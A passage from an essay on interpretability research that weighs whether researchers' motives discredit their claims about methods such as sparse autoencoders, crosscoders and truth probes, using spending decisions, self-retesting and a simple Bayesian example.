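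Cutting resources for a method is harder to fake than conceding its flaws. In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's team named scaling sparse autoencoders and studying their basic science as its two main goals. Google DeepMind later said it had deprioritized this work because the method, though not useless, didn't seem useful enough to justify the field's level of investment. This is strong evidence against reputation-saving, though the release of a larger suite of dictionaries that December makes it less clear-cut.

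But spending doesn't always have to fall, because a new task that is more valuable than the old one may deserve a larger budget. Grosse and colleagues had to spend more to apply influence functions to a model with 52 billion parameters, and nobody could have learned how the method behaves at that scale without that spending. Whether spending falls is most informative when the new claim is clearly smaller than the old one, as it is for sparse autoencoders.

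How readily people test their own claims may be more revealing than any of these signs. Nanda worked on the study that reported an advantage for sparse autoencoders in comparing models, and then on the retest in which most of that advantage disappeared. Dumas and Minder repaired crosscoders, then helped develop a simpler method that often makes them unnecessary. Kantamneni and Engels wrote that they had really wanted sparse autoencoders to win.

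### Why motives don't settle the question

A method may work even if its proponents defend it only to protect their careers. Movva and colleagues' reasons for building HypotheSAEs don't affect whether it finds concepts that predict clicks on new headlines.

A motive to defend a method makes someone's endorsement of it less informative. Suppose proponents would defend a method 95% of the time if it were useful and 90% of the time if it weren't. Hearing them defend it should raise a reader's confidence that it is useful from 50% to only about 51%. Their defence is very weak evidence for the method, but it is not evidence against it. Suppose also that a useful method would pass a certain test 80% of the time and a useless one 10% of the time. A pass should raise the same reader's confidence from 50% to 89%, even if a proponent ran the test, provided they ran it properly and would have reported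 a failure.

Critics can have motives too. Developers of a new truth probe benefit if CCS does badly, and a researcher can build a reputation by refuting a popular method. If motives were enough to dismiss a result, we would have to dismiss these negative findings too.

Motives matter most for choices that readers can't see, such as how many tasks the researchers tried before finding one where the method did well, and how much effort they put into the baseline. A reader who suspects a self-serving motive can ask for the full list of attempts or wait for someone else to repeat the comparison.
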